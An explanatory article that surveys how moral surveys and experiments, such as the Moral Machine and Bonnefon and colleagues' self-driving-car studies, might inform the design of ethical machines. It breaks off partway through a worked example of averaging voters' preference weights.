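# Surveys of public moral judgment as a guide to designing ethical machines

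## What experimental ethics is and where it can enter the design of a machine

Experimental ethics is the study of moral judgment through surveys and experiments. Researchers describe a situation to people, usually in a short written story, and record what those people think someone in it ought to do. Machine ethics aims to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways. Since 2015, some researchers have proposed combining the two by using moral surveys to help decide how autonomous machines should act. They began with self-driving cars and went on to the allocation of donor organs and to language models. Other researchers think this is a mistake, and much of the disagreement is about what surveys of moral opinion are useful for.

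### How trolley problems became experiments

Philosophers commonly test a moral theory against imagined cases. If the theory implies that an act is right but nearly everyone thinks the act monstrous, that counts against the theory or at least calls for an explanation. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, call this the method of cases. Their examples include trolley cases, in which some people will live only if others die. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the best-known one in 1967, in which the driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto another where there is only one. Most people say the driver should switch to the second track. In a later variant, a bystander on a footbridge can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man into its path. Most people object to that, although in both cases one person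 dies and five live.

Such cases suit experiments because a researcher can change one detail and keep the rest the same. If she randomly assigns readers to the switch version or the push version and the two groups answer differently, she can attribute the difference to that detail. In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues published a study in which people judged trolley cases while in a brain scanner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*, most participants approved of pulling a switch to divert the trolley, and fewer approved of the push. Greene's group linked the reluctance to push to brain regions associated with emotion. Other researchers have contested that interpretation, and a large experimental literature has developed around it.

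This work differs from a lecturer's show of hands in its method. The philosopher Frank Jackson suggested in 1998 that philosophers could usually learn what ordinary people find intuitive by consulting their own reactions or by trying cases on their students. Experimenters take more precautions, as Sytsma and colleagues explain. Each student fills in a separate questionnaire, so that nobody is swayed by the others' answers. Someone with no authority over the students may hand it out. The researcher then tallies the answers and uses statistics to generalize from the sample to a wider population. Samples have grown, and researchers increasingly register their hypotheses publicly before collecting data.

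The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls studies of particular practical problems "experimental applied ethics" and gives the example of how a self-driving car should respond when it cannot save everyone. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan called for such studies in *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics* (2015). The Moral Machine, an online survey launched in 2016, collected about 40 million choices about crashes.

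### Intuitions, considered judgments and stated preferences

Answers to a moral survey can express moral intuitions or considered judgments. A moral intuition is a judgment about a case made without explicit reasoning. A considered judgment is made by someone who knows the facts, has had time to reflect and has tried to set bias aside. Suppose a researcher asks whether a hospital should give its last intensive-care bed to the younger of two patients. A respondent who answers at once, without any reasoning she could report, expresses an intuition. If she then learns each patient's chances, takes a day to think and tries to discount the fact that her own mother is seventy, her new answer is a considered judgment. She may give the same answer both times.

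The researcher could also describe two hospitals, one with a rule that favours the young and one without, and ask the respondent which she would pick for herself. Her answer is a stated preference, meaning what she says she would choose, and she might choose differently once she was ill. The answer might not be a moral judgment, since she may just be looking after her own interests.

Quick online questionnaires mostly gather intuitions and stated preferences. Considered judgments are harder to collect, because the researcher has to give respondents information and time to think. Anyone designing a machine from survey data therefore has to check which of these the questionnaire collected.

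### Three theories of right and wrong

A normative theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Three such theories come up often in arguments about machines.

According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, with everyone's counting equally. Act utilitarians apply that test to each act, while rule utilitarians apply it to rules. Rule utilitarians can therefore approve of an act that does less good than an alternative if it follows a rule that does the most good in general.

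Kantian ethics, named after the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, holds that an act is permissible only if the person acting could will that everyone act on the same principle, and that nobody may use another person merely as a means. Intentions matter a great deal. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a man who intends to deceive a woman about the shortest way to work but, being misinformed, tells her the truth. A Kantian would still call his act wrong.

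Contractualists hold that right acts are those we can justify to each person they affect. In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every set of principles that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time, so that many small objections do not simply add up to outweigh one grave objection.

A builder who has settled on one of these theories still has a good deal to decide. Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines and listed the practical difficulties that each type of theory raises. A machine that maximises utility needs a definition of utility. In simple trolley cases designers count survivors, but outside them most would rather measure happiness or well-being, and a change of measure can change the answer. A machine that follows duties needs rules at the right level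 of detail, with every exception written in, and some way to proceed when two rules conflict. (Contractualism has no category of its own in their classification.)

### Building from principles and building from examples

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) began their case for the field in *Why Machine Ethics?* with an out-of-control driverless train. They imagined that its computer had detected five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, and asked whether the system should take that into account. They set aside whether a machine can really be a moral agent and compared several ways to engineer one that acts as if it were. Researchers usually sort these approaches into top-down and bottom-up, a division the three had proposed a little earlier.

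In top-down design, the builder picks a moral theory or a set of rules, translates it into statements that a program can evaluate, and has the machine check its options against them. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) cites two principles that designers have tried to formalise, Kant's categorical imperative and Aquinas's doctrine of double effect (roughly, that a person may cause some harms she foresees but does not intend). The resulting behaviour is predictable, and engineers can often verify it because, as *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out, methods for verifying programs that reason with symbols have a long history. But moral principles are stated in ordinary language, and translating them into code may lose some of their meaning. Allen and colleagues add that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible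 acts, or none, and that an act's consequences continue without limit, so no computer could work through them all.

In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples. The builder labels many cases as, for instance, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and trains a model to reproduce the labels and extend them to new cases. Alternatively, the machine learns by trial and error and receives a reward when it behaves well. Allen and colleagues compared the bottom-up approach to bringing up a child, and noted that it is not very reliable with children either. The builder doesn't have to state a moral theory, but the labels have to be consistent, and Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that the machine may pick up the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those in its training data. The machine's behavior is also harder to verify, because any guarantee is probabilistic and depends on strong assumptions.

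Hybrid designs mix the two. In one common arrangement, the machine learns from data how good or bad various outcomes are, and the builder programs in a theory that determines what to do with those values.

Moral surveys suit bottom-up design because they produce the kind of labelled cases that a learning system needs, but neither requires the other. Labels can also come from doctors, judges or the designers themselves, and a committee can turn a survey finding into a written rule without machine learning.

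### Four points of entry

An example helps show where survey data can enter a machine's design. A self-driving car's brakes fail. The car can still steer, but it must hit either one child or two elderly people, and whoever it hits will die. Its passengers are safe either way.

The designers first have to decide which features of the situation count. The number of people is an obvious candidate. Age is much more contentious, and if it does not count, the car faces a choice between one person and two. Researchers can ask the public about this directly in a survey, and they have done so for kidney allocation. Some patients have a willing donor whose kidney does not suit them, and a kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants, and often several sets tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020)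 describes a way to break the ties using ordinary people's judgments. Participants first said which attributes of a patient it would be acceptable to use at all, and most rejected race, for instance.

The same study shows how a survey can set the weights of the remaining features. Participants saw pairs of patient profiles that differed only in the acceptable attributes and said which patient should have priority. The researchers used those choices to estimate a weight for each profile. The exact size of the weights mattered little beyond the order in which they ranked the profiles. Using the weights mainly affected patient-donor pairs with hard-to-match blood types, whose chances of a match rose or fell significantly with their weights. The researchers noted that real use would mean consulting experts on the choice of attributes and involving policy-makers, doctors and participants in the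 exchange.

The car is a harder case in one respect, because people's attributes can compete with the number of people saved. The kidney program avoids this conflict by using its weights only after it has secured the largest number of transplants. A ranking of individuals can show that people would rather save a child than an elderly person, but not whether they would rather save one child than two elderly people. The car's designers also need to know how much more the child counts.

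A manufacturer, regulator or ethics committee can also use survey data when drafting rules, and none of the survey's numbers need go into the car. Drafters choosing between "minimise the number of deaths" and "never select anyone by age" could use a survey to find out how people understand each wording and which exceptions they would want. Allen and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which a machine may never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch for the sake of other goals. A survey could show whether people think a given rule should be hard or soft, but the drafters would still have to decide whether they should follow public opinion.

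Lastly, people can judge the finished machine. The builders show them what the car does in a range of cases and ask whether it acted acceptably. Tolmeijer and colleagues list comparison with the verdicts of non-experts as one way to test an ethical machine, along with comparison with experts and with the law. They explain that none of these is an obvious standard, because people dispute whether objective moral facts exist, whereas whether a photograph shows a giraffe is a matter of fact. Colin Allen and two colleagues had earlier considered a Moral Turing Test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of actions by a human and by a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. Allen and his colleagues recognized that this may set too low a standard, since people often behave badly.

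### Four jobs for a survey result

Designers can want different things from a survey even when it enters the design at the same point. If seven in ten respondents would have the car spare the child, designers could use that figure for any of four purposes.

The figure might serve as a forecast of how people will react to a given policy. A manufacturer that wants to avoid public outrage, or a government that wants people to use safer cars, has reason to want this forecast. It is useful if people later behave as their answers suggest, whether or not the seven in ten are morally right.

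Designers might instead use the figure as a target for the machine to imitate. They then need reasonably consistent judgments on a great many cases similar to those the car will meet. They also need a rule for turning divided opinion into one decision, because sparing the child seven times out of ten would not count as agreeing with the public.

Treating the figure as evidence of what is right is a bolder step, because it assumes that the respondents were in a good position to judge. A finding that their answers depended on prejudice, or on the order of the questions, would badly weaken that assumption. Experimental philosophers are divided on the use of intuitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a positive programme, which builds theories that accommodate people's intuitions, from a negative one, which uses experiments to undermine the appeal to intuitions. There is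 also the old objection that no description of what people think can by itself establish what anyone ought to do.

Some also hope that a survey could give a machine's decisions legitimacy, much as a vote does for laws. Citizens who lose a vote generally accept that the result binds them, even if they think the majority mistaken, because they had a say. A survey's legitimacy would depend on who took part and on what terms. An online sample with hardly any elderly people would be a poor basis for a rule about when a car may hit elderly people, even if the answers were thoughtful.

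The main views differ on which of these purposes moral surveys should serve. Some researchers use surveys chiefly to learn what the public will accept. Others would have machines learn and combine people's judgments, and tend to claim some democratic legitimacy for the result. A third group would leave the rules to moral theory and law, and holds that majority support for a rule neither proves it right nor gives anyone the authority to impose it. Some philosophers take a position between these. They count survey answers as evidence once researchers have screened them for bias, and would then adjust principles and judgments until they fit each other, a method known as reflective equilibrium.

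## The view that surveys show what the public will accept

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan wanted surveys about self-driving cars mainly as forecasts of how the public would react to them.

### Three demands on a crash rule

Bonnefon and colleagues started from crashes in which somebody will be harmed whatever the car does. Engineers program the car in advance, so somebody has to choose a rule for distributing the harm. Bonnefon and colleagues think the rule has to be reasonably consistent without causing public outrage or discouraging buyers.

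These demands can conflict. Suppose a car can avoid several pedestrians only by hitting a single passer-by, and most people think it should hit the passer-by. A manufacturer that wants to avoid outrage therefore programs the car to minimise deaths. Consistency then requires the car to drive into a wall and kill its owner when that would save several pedestrians, and buyers may not want such a car. If the manufacturer makes an exception for owners, it has to explain why an owner's life counts for more than a passer-by's.

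The three researchers gave the demand about buyers moral as well as commercial weight. They cited an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents. If that is right, anything that keeps people in ordinary cars leads to more deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and that self-driving cars would kill 100. Crashes that force a choice between lives are rare, so a better crash rule might save one or two of those 100, while a rule that delayed the switch by a year would lead to 900 more deaths. On figures like these, the rule's effect on sales matters much more than the deaths it directly prevents. The argument therefore depends on the factual claim that people will avoid cars whose crash rules they dislike.

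Existing trolley experiments could not test that claim because they involved a human decision-maker and did not ask participants about buying a vehicle. Bonnefon and colleagues wanted psychologists to adapt the method to cars and to ask about purchases, expectations and laws as well as right and wrong. They proposed that survey data should "inform" the rules, not "dictate" them. A regulator could still choose an unpopular rule, knowing that she would have to defend it.

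### The surveys of 2015

The three researchers ran their first surveys in June 2015 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each participant 25 cents. In one survey, 402 people read about a car that could save one or ten pedestrians by swerving into a barrier and killing the person inside. The researchers varied whether a human driver or the car made the choice, and whether participants pictured themselves or a stranger in the seat. Only the number of pedestrians detectably affected how moral participants thought the sacrifice was. But participants were more willing to have the law require the sacrifice when a self-driving car made the choice than when a human driver did.

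In another survey, 310 people divided 100 points among three programs: always stay on course, always swerve, or pick at random. They gave more points to the program that sacrifices the passenger when thinking about other people's cars than when thinking about buying one themselves. In the third survey, of 201 people, about three-quarters said a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten people, but fewer than two-thirds expected manufacturers to program cars that way.

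The researchers published a fuller set of six surveys in *Science* in 2016. *Driving on autopilot*, from Science in the Classroom, reprints the paper with notes for students. The surveys ran between June and November 2015 and included 1,928 US residents, again from Mechanical Turk. In the first, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They placed the most moral program at a median of 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties).

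Approval of sacrificing the passenger depended heavily on the number of pedestrians saved, which the second survey varied from one to a hundred. An average of only 23% approved when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

The third survey asked some participants to imagine a relative in the car with them. This lowered their moral approval of the sacrifice, though approval stayed above the midpoint of the scale. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car was only 50 for one that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and the relative.

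In the fourth survey, participants again had 100 points to divide among programs. A program that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a program for other people's cars, and 33 as a program for the participant's own car.

### Why this is a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but each person does better still by leaving the cooperating to others. Self-driving cars could create one. In an imaginary town, each car carries one person, and every crash that forces a choice pits that person against ten pedestrians. Each such crash kills ten people if all cars protect their passengers, but only one if all cars minimise deaths. A resident who expects to be on foot as often as anyone else would want the town's cars to minimise deaths.

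She can choose only her own car, though. When she is walking, her safety depends on other people's cars, and her own car affects her safety only when she is in it. She is therefore safer with a car that protects its passengers, whatever her neighbours buy. If everyone reasons like this, they all buy protective cars and ten people die in each crash, although all the residents would have preferred the other outcome.

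Governments often use regulation to deal with social dilemmas. Some require vaccination before a child starts school, for example, because parents who refuse it put other children at risk. The last two of the six surveys tested whether people would welcome a similar solution for cars. In the fifth, participants rated the sacrifice as highly moral, but their average support for legally requiring it was below 50 out of 100 in every version. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties.

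Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan concluded that regulation might be both necessary and counterproductive. A law could require the kind of self-driving car that people want on the road, but if people responded by keeping their old cars, the delay might cause more deaths than the law would prevent.

The gap between 59 and 21 is large, but the people surveyed had just imagined their own death or, in some versions, the death of their child, which shoppers don't usually think about. The researchers expected crash dilemmas to weigh heavily in public decisions because they are so vivid. That is plausible, but a survey that presents the dilemma to every participant cannot show how many people would think of it unprompted. The researchers also warned that they had measured opinion at the very start of a public debate and that it might change.

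### How the Moral Machine worked

Six surveys of Americans could cover only a few features of a crash. A designer might also want to know whether people think the car should consider age or whether a pedestrian is crossing against the light, and whether people in Japan and Brazil agree. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues built a website to study these questions and eventually offered it in ten languages. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) reports that visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions on the site.

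Each screen showed a visitor two pictures of a car with failed brakes. The car stayed on course in one and swerved in the other, and each outcome killed a different group of one to five characters. The visitor answered the question of what the car should do by clicking on the outcome she preferred. The 20 possible characters included a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog.

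The scenarios varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- the young or the old
- women or men
- fit or large people
- people of higher or lower social status
- pedestrians or passengers
- people crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving

Each session had 13 scenarios. Twelve focused on the first six factors, two for each, and the other combined characters at random. The program randomized the remaining three factors in every scenario. Afterward, visitors saw how their choices compared with other people's and could answer questions about themselves.

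The way the program composed the groups limits what the answers can show. According to the supplement to Awad and colleagues' paper, scenarios about age had equal numbers on both sides, such as a boy against a man or an elderly man. Scenarios about numbers put a group against an identical group with extra members. Neither type made visitors weigh age against numbers, so a choice between saving one child and saving two elderly people could appear only in the random scenario in each session.

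### What the AMCE measures

If scenarios differ in several features at once, a researcher cannot tell from one choice which feature mattered. Conjoint analysis solves this by randomising the features and comparing results over many choices. Market researchers can use it to find out how much buyers care about a phone's battery or camera, and political scientists use it to study how voters choose between candidates.

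The main result is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For a feature with two values, such as young and old, one can write it like this:

AMCE = Σᵣ [ P(spared | young, r) − P(spared | old, r) ] × p(r)

Here r stands for everything else in the scenario, including who is in the other group, and p(r) is how often that combination occurs. For each combination, the researcher takes the probability that visitors spare a young group and subtracts the probability that they spare an old one. She then averages these differences, giving common combinations more weight. If the program has fully randomised the features, she can just take the share of young groups that visitors spared and subtract the share of old groups that they spared.

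The AMCE for age was 0.49, which is the difference between the probability of sparing the younger group and the probability of sparing the older one. Because a younger group always faced an older one in these scenarios, the two probabilities add up to one, so visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The figure does not mean that 49% of people would spare the young, or that a child is worth 1.49 adults.

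The calculation assumes that a visitor's answer does not depend on which scenarios she has already seen or which side of the screen each outcome appears on, and that the program assigns features at random. Complete randomisation would have produced absurd scenarios, such as passengers who cross the road illegally, so Awad and colleagues ruled out some combinations. They then compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenarios without traffic lights.

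The average also depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose visitors favour the young by 0.6 when both groups are on foot and by 0.4 when one group is in the car. If the two situations are equally common, the AMCE is 0.5. If nine scenarios in ten have both groups on foot, it rises to 0.58, even though visitors' preferences are the same. The program's mix of crashes was a design choice and did not reflect how often each kind happens on real roads.

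Which groups are paired matters even more. In the main results, young groups never faced equally young groups. The team later added a few such scenarios but left them out of the analysis. If the team had given these scenarios equal weight, the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species would have halved. When both groups are young, one has to die whatever the visitor thinks, which pulls the young groups' survival rate towards 50%. The age effect would have fallen to about 0.25, even though visitors' opinions were the same.

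### An average effect is not a majority

The AMCE combines how many people are on each side with how consistently each of them chooses. A positive AMCE therefore doesn't imply that most people prefer the feature it measures, though newspapers and policymakers may read it that way.

The AMCE can favour the old even when most respondents lean slightly towards the young. For example, 60% of respondents might spare the young group in 55% of scenarios and the old group in 45%, a difference of 0.1. The other 40% might spare the old every time, a difference of 1.0 in the opposite direction. If everyone answers equally often, the average is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1.0 = −0.34, which favours the old.

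Large effects leave less room for this. Nobody can lean by more than 1.0, so an average of 0.49 requires at least 49% of equally active visitors to lean towards the young. A majority could lean the other way only if it was nearly indifferent and the minority spared the young almost without exception, so it is a safe guess that most visitors favoured the young. The preference for staying on course, by contrast, had an AMCE of only 0.06. The result would be the same if 7% of visitors always let the car go straight on and the other 93% very slightly preferred swerving.

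Whether the average is the right figure depends on the question. It is useful for estimating how often the car's choices would match the public's across many different crashes. Predicting a referendum on a single rule requires the share of people on each side. Predicting protests requires knowing how strongly people feel, which neither figure measures. A respondent may spare the old every time because the rule is convenient, without caring much what real cars do.

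### Agreement and disagreement between countries

Visitors most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for people crossing legally, people of high status, the fit, women and pedestrians. Among the nearly half a million visitors who gave details about themselves, none of the six characteristics the team examined (age, education, sex, income, politics and religion) reversed any of the nine preferences. Male visitors, for instance, favoured sparing women over men, though less strongly than female visitors did.

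Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, using an algorithm to group those with similar values for the nine AMCEs. This produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Visitors from the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people more strongly, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

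The differences between countries followed patterns that social scientists already knew. Visitors from countries culturally closer to the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, gave answers closer to the American ones, with a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally. In poorer countries with weaker legal institutions, visitors were more lenient towards people who crossed illegally.

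These correlations matter because the participants were people who had heard of the site and wanted to play, and they may not have resembled their compatriots. The team took the match with known cultural patterns as a sign that the data were reliable. It does suggest that the answers were more than random clicking. But it cannot show that the survey measured the strength of a preference accurately in either Japan or Brazil, because the gap between the two could be about right even if visitors in both countries differed from their compatriots in the same way.

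Awad and colleagues noted that visitors to their website probably resembled the internet-connected people who would be the first to buy self-driving cars. That helps a manufacturer forecast early sales. Public outrage is harder to forecast from this sample, because people who have never heard of the website, such as some elderly pedestrians, are also exposed to the cars and can also write to their member of parliament.

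The team drew a restrained conclusion. The three strong preferences could be building blocks for a discussion of universal machine ethics, even if policymakers ended up rejecting some of them. They described cultural disagreement as substantial but perhaps not fatal to the search for common rules. (Other researchers went further and built voting systems on the data.)

### The team's defence

Five of the website's creators answered its many critics in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that ordinary people may be biased or badly informed and that experts should decide on ethical trade-offs, but argued that the experts would still do better if they knew what the public thought. Experts who agree with the public can go ahead with more confidence, and those who disagree can prepare to explain why. When experts cannot agree, they may use public preferences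 to break the tie.

Their example was Germany, where an expert commission had drawn up ethical rules for automated driving. Both the commission and the website's visitors put human life ahead of animals, but the commission prohibited any distinction by age. The team thought the commission should expect a strong backlash if a car killed children to spare older people, though they did not conclude that it was wrong. Members of the team pointed out in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, that the commission had also recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries while forbidding anyone to offset victims against one another. An engineer would struggle to follow both instructions, and they suggested that public opinion could break the tie in such cases.

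A second criticism was that the scenarios are much simpler than real crashes and very unlikely to happen. Awad and colleagues replied that simple scenarios let researchers isolate one factor at a time, and that even one dramatic crash could badly damage public trust. They also linked the dilemmas to everyday driving. A car between a truck and a cyclist can move a little closer to either, and each small adjustment shifts risk from one person to another. Over millions of miles, those shifts add up to deaths. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program reduces this to 15 passengers and five cyclists, and another to one passenger and 19 cyclists. Either way, 20 people die, and somebody has to choose between the programs. The team conceded that data from simple dilemmas do not settle this choice, but offered them as a starting point for studying it.

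Other critics doubted that choices on a screen match what people would do in a real emergency. The team answered that this didn't matter, because they wanted to know what people think is best when they can consider the question calmly, and a programmed car can do better than a panicking driver. This is a good answer if the aim is to find out how people think a car should behave, but it gives less support to the argument from acceptance, which depends on what people will later do as buyers, voters and protesters. Those actions can differ from survey answers as much as a driver's reflexes do.

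Awad and colleagues sometimes extrapolated beyond their data. Visitors from every country spared people crossing legally more often than people crossing illegally, but the preference was stronger in the Netherlands and Singapore than in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The team suggested that a rule favouring law-abiding pedestrians might be widely accepted in the first two countries and cause anger in the other three. But visitors from those three countries also favoured people crossing legally, and the survey didn't measure whether such a rule would make anyone angry.

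The team also set out in Behavioral Scientist how governments should use such a tool. They compared it with opinion polls, which are costly and seldom reveal people's reasons, and with public comment periods, which mostly attract people who already follow the issue. A website can reach far more people and randomise what they see. But a government would need to survey a representative sample of its own citizens before relying on the results, and nobody should program the answers directly into cars. The Moral Machine did not let visitors choose to have the car treat everyone equally, an omission that the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later challenged.

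### Would a law change what people accept?

Public reaction is also harder to forecast if the policy itself changes people's minds. A regulator might drop a rule because people dislike it, even though they would have accepted it once it became law. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019), Bert Huang, a law professor at Columbia University, tested for this effect with 952 American adults. He gave them a story in which an artificial pilot called Charlie is driving a car when a tree falls into the road. Charlie swerves, and the car heads for two cyclists. Charlie can either seriously injure both of them or swerve again into a ditch and seriously injure the car's passenger.

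Huang told one group that the law required cars to prioritise their passengers, a second that it required cars to minimise casualties without favouring passengers, and a third that there was no law on the matter. All three groups then learned that Charlie had chosen the ditch, and judged whether that choice was morally prohibited, permissible or required.

| What participants learned about the law | Prohibited | Permissible | Required |
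|---|---|---|---|
| Cars must protect their passengers | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| Cars must minimise casualties | 9% | 46% | 45% |
| There is no law on this | 8% | 57% | 35% |

Participants' moral judgments shifted toward the law they heard about. Under the casualty-minimising law, 45% called the sacrifice morally required, compared with 31% under the passenger-protecting law. Huang saw a possible feedback loop, in which people come to judge crashes by a rule that lawmakers have adopted, and their approval then strengthens support for the rule.

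The effect had limits, since the largest group under each law called the sacrifice permissible. Even under the law that made cars protect their passengers, nearly twice as many people thought the sacrifice required as thought it prohibited. Huang used one story and two imaginary laws, and some participants may have guessed what he was looking for. He also asked people to judge a decision after the event, not whether they would buy the car. A law could make people more inclined to praise the sacrifice without making them more willing to ride in a car that might make it.

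Researchers could use his method to improve a forecast by telling different groups that different laws are in force and comparing their reactions, which would give each candidate rule its own forecast. Asking people whether they would like a law that does not yet exist, as the 2015 surveys did, may underestimate how acceptable they would find the law once it was in force.

Huang also asked the participants who thought the sacrifice was prohibited which parties bore some moral responsibility for it, and let them name more than one. Two-thirds named the company that had created Charlie, 43% the lawmakers, 32% the car's owner and 11% Charlie. A manufacturer worried about outrage therefore could not count on lawmakers taking all the blame.

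### Applying a rule and making a decision

People may react to the role a machine plays as well as to the outcome it produces. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguished between deciding what is morally acceptable and applying moral rules that others have set. They asked 302 Americans to imagine a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour among its suppliers. For half of them, the company had adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them, while for the rest it had no standards and needed someone to define them. Participants used a slider to show whether they thought a human or an AI system would produce the more ethical outcome, with 100 indicating the strongest preference for the AI.

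Participants were roughly neutral between a human and a machine for applying the rules (an average of 46.9), but clearly preferred a human for making them (34.5). Those who discussed applying the rules more often said that an AI would have no hidden motives, while those who discussed making them more often argued that moral questions need a human being.

Four earlier experiments by the same team compared only human and AI rule-followers, and in those, participants favored the AI. In one, with 299 participants, people rated a bank at 5.24 out of 7 when an AI system checked its compliance with ethical standards and at 4.21 when an executive did. They also suspected the executive more strongly of ulterior motives. The company in these stories always stood to profit from breaking the rules, which gave participants a reason to distrust its staff.

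None of this research involved cars. If the result carries over, a manufacturer might meet less resistance by explaining that its cars follow a public rule than by letting people think each car weighs up lives for itself. That would affect how companies and governments present crash rules, and make it important who writes them. The result can be reconciled with the 2015 finding that government regulation made people less willing to buy, since people may accept a machine that applies rules and still object to a particular rule that could kill them.

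### From survey answers to behaviour

Some evidence suggests that crash rules can cause companies trouble. Huang recounts that in 2016, news stories reported that a Mercedes-Benz representative had said the company's future cars would put their occupants ahead of pedestrians. He may only have meant that a car should save the person it is certain to save. Daimler, the parent company, issued a press release denying any such preference. The episode fits the prediction that a rule attractive to buyers could offend everyone else. Daimler took the bad publicity seriously, but the episode does not show that it lost any customers.

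The Moral Machine's creators also worried that talk of deadly dilemmas might frighten people away from self-driving cars. They checked whether people who already knew about the dilemmas had a worse opinion of the cars, and whether showing the dilemmas to newcomers lowered their opinion. Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that they found no statistical evidence of either effect. This gives some reason to doubt that crash ethics weighs heavily on people's general attitude to the cars. The answers about buying suggest that a specific rule could still put people off.

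To settle the matter, researchers would need to observe what people do. They could tell some passengers how a robotaxi would behave in an unavoidable crash, tell others nothing, and see who books another ride. They would also need to compare any effect with those of price, waiting time and the company's safety record. A robotaxi passenger pays for a single trip, not a car, so the purchase intentions people reported in 2015 may be a poor guide to what she will do.

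## The view that machines should learn and combine people's judgments

When surveys are used only to forecast public reaction, a regulator or manufacturer must still choose the rule. Some computer scientists instead propose programs that learn from survey answers what each person values, combine the results and act on them.

### The case for a vote

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) starts from the lack of agreement in ethics. Philosophers have argued for centuries without settling on moral principles that engineers could program. If designers wait for them to agree, a car whose brakes have failed will still hit somebody, and who it hits will depend on some detail of the software that nobody chose for moral reasons.

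Voting is a familiar way for people to reach a decision when they can't persuade one another, and it treats them as equals by giving each person's opinion the same weight. By contrast, an engineer who programs her preferred moral theory into a fleet of cars imposes it on everyone who shares the road with them.

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues suggested that combined judgments might be morally better than any one person's, because individual mistakes would cancel out. That works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but a prejudice that most people share would remain in the combined judgment.

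Noothigattu and colleagues proposed that the car use the vote only when it had no technical way to avoid a crash and the law didn't settle what to do. Ethicists and legislators could add principles over time, and the car would then use the vote only where those principles gave no answer.

People can't vote during a crash, so a machine has to get their votes another way. Yu, Shen and colleagues add in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the possible actions may vastly outnumber the voters. But many actions share features, such as the number of people harmed. A program that has learned how much a voter cares about each feature can estimate how she would vote on a crash she has never seen.

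### From choices to weights

Noothigattu and colleagues took their votes from the Moral Machine, which had by then collected 18,254,285 usable choices from 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty are counts of each type of character, such as girls, doctors and dogs. The other three represent the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

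The program estimates 23 weights for each voter, one per feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives that voter's score for an outcome. People are not perfectly consistent, so the program assumes that a voter usually, but not always, picks the outcome with the higher score. It uses the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which psychologists developed for comparisons of this kind:

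P(voter chooses x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here x and z are the feature lists of the two outcomes, β is the voter's list of weights, and β · (x − z) is the difference between the two scores. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns that difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84%, and 2 gives 98%. The program searches for the weights that make the voter's answers most probable.

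Next, the method averages the weights across all voters, feature by feature. In an emergency, the car uses these averages to score each outcome it can still reach and picks the highest-scoring one. The averaging happens in advance because running 1.3 million separate models on the spot would take too long.

The car that must hit either one child or two elderly people needs only two features, the number of children spared and the number of elderly people spared. Suppose there are three voters with these weights:

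| Voter | Weight per child | Weight per elderly person | Score for sparing the child | Score for sparing the two elderly people | Chance of choosing the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 58% |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 27% |
| Carla | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 54% |
| Average weights | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 46% |

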